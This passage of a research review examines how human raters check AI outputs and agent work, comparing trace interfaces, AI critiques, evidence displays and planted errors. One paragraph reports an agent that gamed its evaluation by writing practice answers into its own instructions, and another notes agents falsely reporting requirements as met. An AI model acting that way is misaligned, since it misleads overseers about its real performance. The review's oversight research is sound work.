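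All of these estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could help substantially or do some harm. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

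One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers wrote the annotations from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The interface made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence about the outcome.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, report better results for a different task. Their interface separates an agent's reasoning, actions, files and timing into different views. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question with 93% accuracy using AgentGUI, and 145 seconds with 80% accuracy using the dashboard. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard while the other seven averaged about 84%, so the typical gain in accuracy was probably smaller than 13 points.

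In the quiz used to test AgentGUI, people looked up facts, such as what the agent had spent its time on or which files it had produced, and were told where to look. A rater has to decide whether the work is good, often without knowing which facts matter. In one of the recorded runs, the agent broke the rules by writing the answers to its practice questions into its own instructions. It scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. Asking people whether to accept this agent's work would have been a better test of AgentGUI as an interface for raters.

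### Critiques written by AI

A developer can have another AI model look for faults in an output instead of reorganising it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these ratings. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had identified them.

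In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers working alone caught far fewer inserted bugs than a critic model, even though they could run the code and spent around 50 minutes on each piece. Reviewers who had the critic's help wrote more complete reviews and outperformed those working alone 60% of the time.

The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Reviewers deleted many of its comments, so the combined reviews had fewer false alarms than the critic's own, but more than reviews by people working alone. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. They could adjust the balance between the two, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

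They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, and in the rest they didn't think it was serious. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some people may also have deferred to the critique.

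McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted feedback. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might add consistent biases of their own. Every rater who sees the same misleading critique may make the same mistake.

Researchers have found similar benefits in translation, where raters mark the errors in a translated text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reviews recent trials in which people who revised automatic error marks found previously missed errors and took up to 12% less time. But automatic marks are often in the wrong place, so raters who revise them have many false ones to remove. In a 2025 competition, the best automatic systems scored 9% to 13% on a measure of how well marks match the true location of errors, compared with 47% for people.

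Correcting an AI also takes more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-written labels on tables of emissions data tended weakly to report fewer errors, which saved them work. Those with a favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, while those with a less favourable view were more accurate overall but also changed more labels that were already correct.

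### Showing evidence or a verdict

An AI assistant can give raters its verdict or only the material behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind. Raters decided whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate, and the researchers compared the raters' answers with carefully checked labels. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this work, and a tenth had no help. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI had little confidence and was right about 60% of the time.

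Showing raters the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that produced a significant overall gain. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those with no help. The evidence improved accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not detectably reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, scoring 86%. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. In another condition, the AI argued for both verdicts, which neither misled raters nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suggest that there may have been too much text to read.

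Whether a verdict helps depends on how often it is right. Let r be the chance that the verdict is right, u the gain in accuracy when it is right, and d the loss when it is wrong. The overall change is

r × u − (1 − r) × d

When r = 0.6, a loss of 22.5 points for wrong verdicts cancels out a gain of 15 points for right ones. When r = 0.9, the same gain would outweigh any possible loss. A verdict is therefore most useful on easy cases, where a developer could use the AI's judgement without asking raters. Jain and colleagues used the AI's judgement for sentences on which it was confident and gave the rest to people who saw the evidence. Together they were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for people without help.

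The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Results from a short trial with new raters may therefore not apply well to people who do the job every week.

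Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two other forms of help on questions that GPT-5-mini found difficult. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on questions it had got wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and didn't get much better at rejecting bad ones.

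The other form of help split each question into smaller ones. People answered the parts on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search, though these gains are partly due to the model, since it wrote the final answers. Accuracy didn't rise on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the AI in it was being deceptive. DxHF also splits text into parts, so raters could judge every claim separately and still miss a misleading overall impression.

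### Matching the remedy to the error

These results make more sense if we separate remedies that improve the observation from those that help the rater form an accurate picture from an observation that was already sufficient.

| Remedy | Step it could repair | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show sources and quotations | From outcome to observation | More accurate fact-checking among less practised raters |
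| Check the end state of an agent's work | From outcome to observation | Raters withdraw many apparent successes, though some may be deferring |
| Delay the judgement until consequences appear | From outcome to observation | Better advice from chatbots trained in a simulated shop |
| Split answers into claims and link them | From observation to picture | Closer match with earlier raters' votes |
| Reorganise an agent's trace | From observation to picture | Faster checking, no clear gain in errors caught |
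| Ask raters to mark the faulty parts | From observation to picture | Higher agreement on flaws in images |
| Show an AI critique | From observation to picture | More faults found, with more false alarms |

A remedy may do nothing if it addresses the wrong step. In the simulated shop, customers couldn't check the chatbot's claim about a television. Splitting the claim into smaller ones would not have helped them, but the product's real specifications or hindsight feedback would have. A rater who has skipped the last paragraph of an answer doesn't need more text, because all the necessary text is already on the screen.

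For agents, checking the end state is often the most direct remedy. In the first study of Magentic-UI, checking the shopping basket would have shown how many items the agent had added, whatever the log recorded. AgentGUI includes an AI manager that compares an agent's files with the task's requirements. In one experiment, a single check by the manager raised a small agent's completion rate from 44% to 78%. Such a check can therefore find missing work, though the manager corrected an agent, not a rater. If raters see the result of a check, they should probably also see the evidence, not only a pass or fail. Otherwise they may defer to the result, as some raters of web agents may have done with a verifier's verdict.

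Prompts meant to make people think critically don't always make them more accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task, where some of the plans and drafts contained planted errors. People were most accurate with a "what if" prompt and least accurate with a prompt about assumptions, which did worse than no prompt. Yet people in studies of Magentic-UI praised its lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors. Whether a prompt helps may depend on whether it directs people toward the actual error.

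Comparison aids can also make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a trial in which people marked errors in two translations side by side instead of separately. These raters agreed more about which translation was better and marked errors more consistently.

### Remedies without a trial

Some promising remedies don't seem to have been tested on people who rate AI outputs. One is to ask raters a comprehension question about the end of each answer before they vote. Raters tend to skip endings, and the question would give them a reason to read them. But they might search only for what they need to answer it. Even raters who read carefully might miss an error, since people often look directly at one without noticing it. Researchers could test this remedy by putting the same false statement near the end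 of many answers and asking only half of the raters the question. If the remedy works, that half should vote against those answers more often than the other raters do.

Developers could also mix outputs with known errors into raters' ordinary work. Researchers already plant errors to study how people check AI. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) added false error marks to translations to test whether people relied too much on such marks. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognised a faulty assessment without changing their own rating of the video. A developer should therefore check whether planted errors change people's votes as well as whether people report them.

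Planted errors might also keep raters alert by making errors less rare. But raters might then raise more false alarms, as people do in visual search, and reject good outputs.

A developer could also use planted errors to correct the votes statistically. Suppose raters miss a fault with probability m and then choose at random. If V is the share of votes for the better answer, the share among raters who noticed the fault is

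(V − m/2) / (1 − m)

In the earlier example of a fault worth 2 units, raters chose the better answer in about 73% of votes, which made the fault seem worth only 1 unit. With m = 0.4, the formula raises this share to 88%, which gives the correct value of 2 units.

The correction is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble catching inserted bugs than natural ones, but the natural bugs in that comparison were ones a rater had already caught. If raters miss 30% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, a developer who uses the 30% figure will value the fault at about 2.7 units instead of 2.
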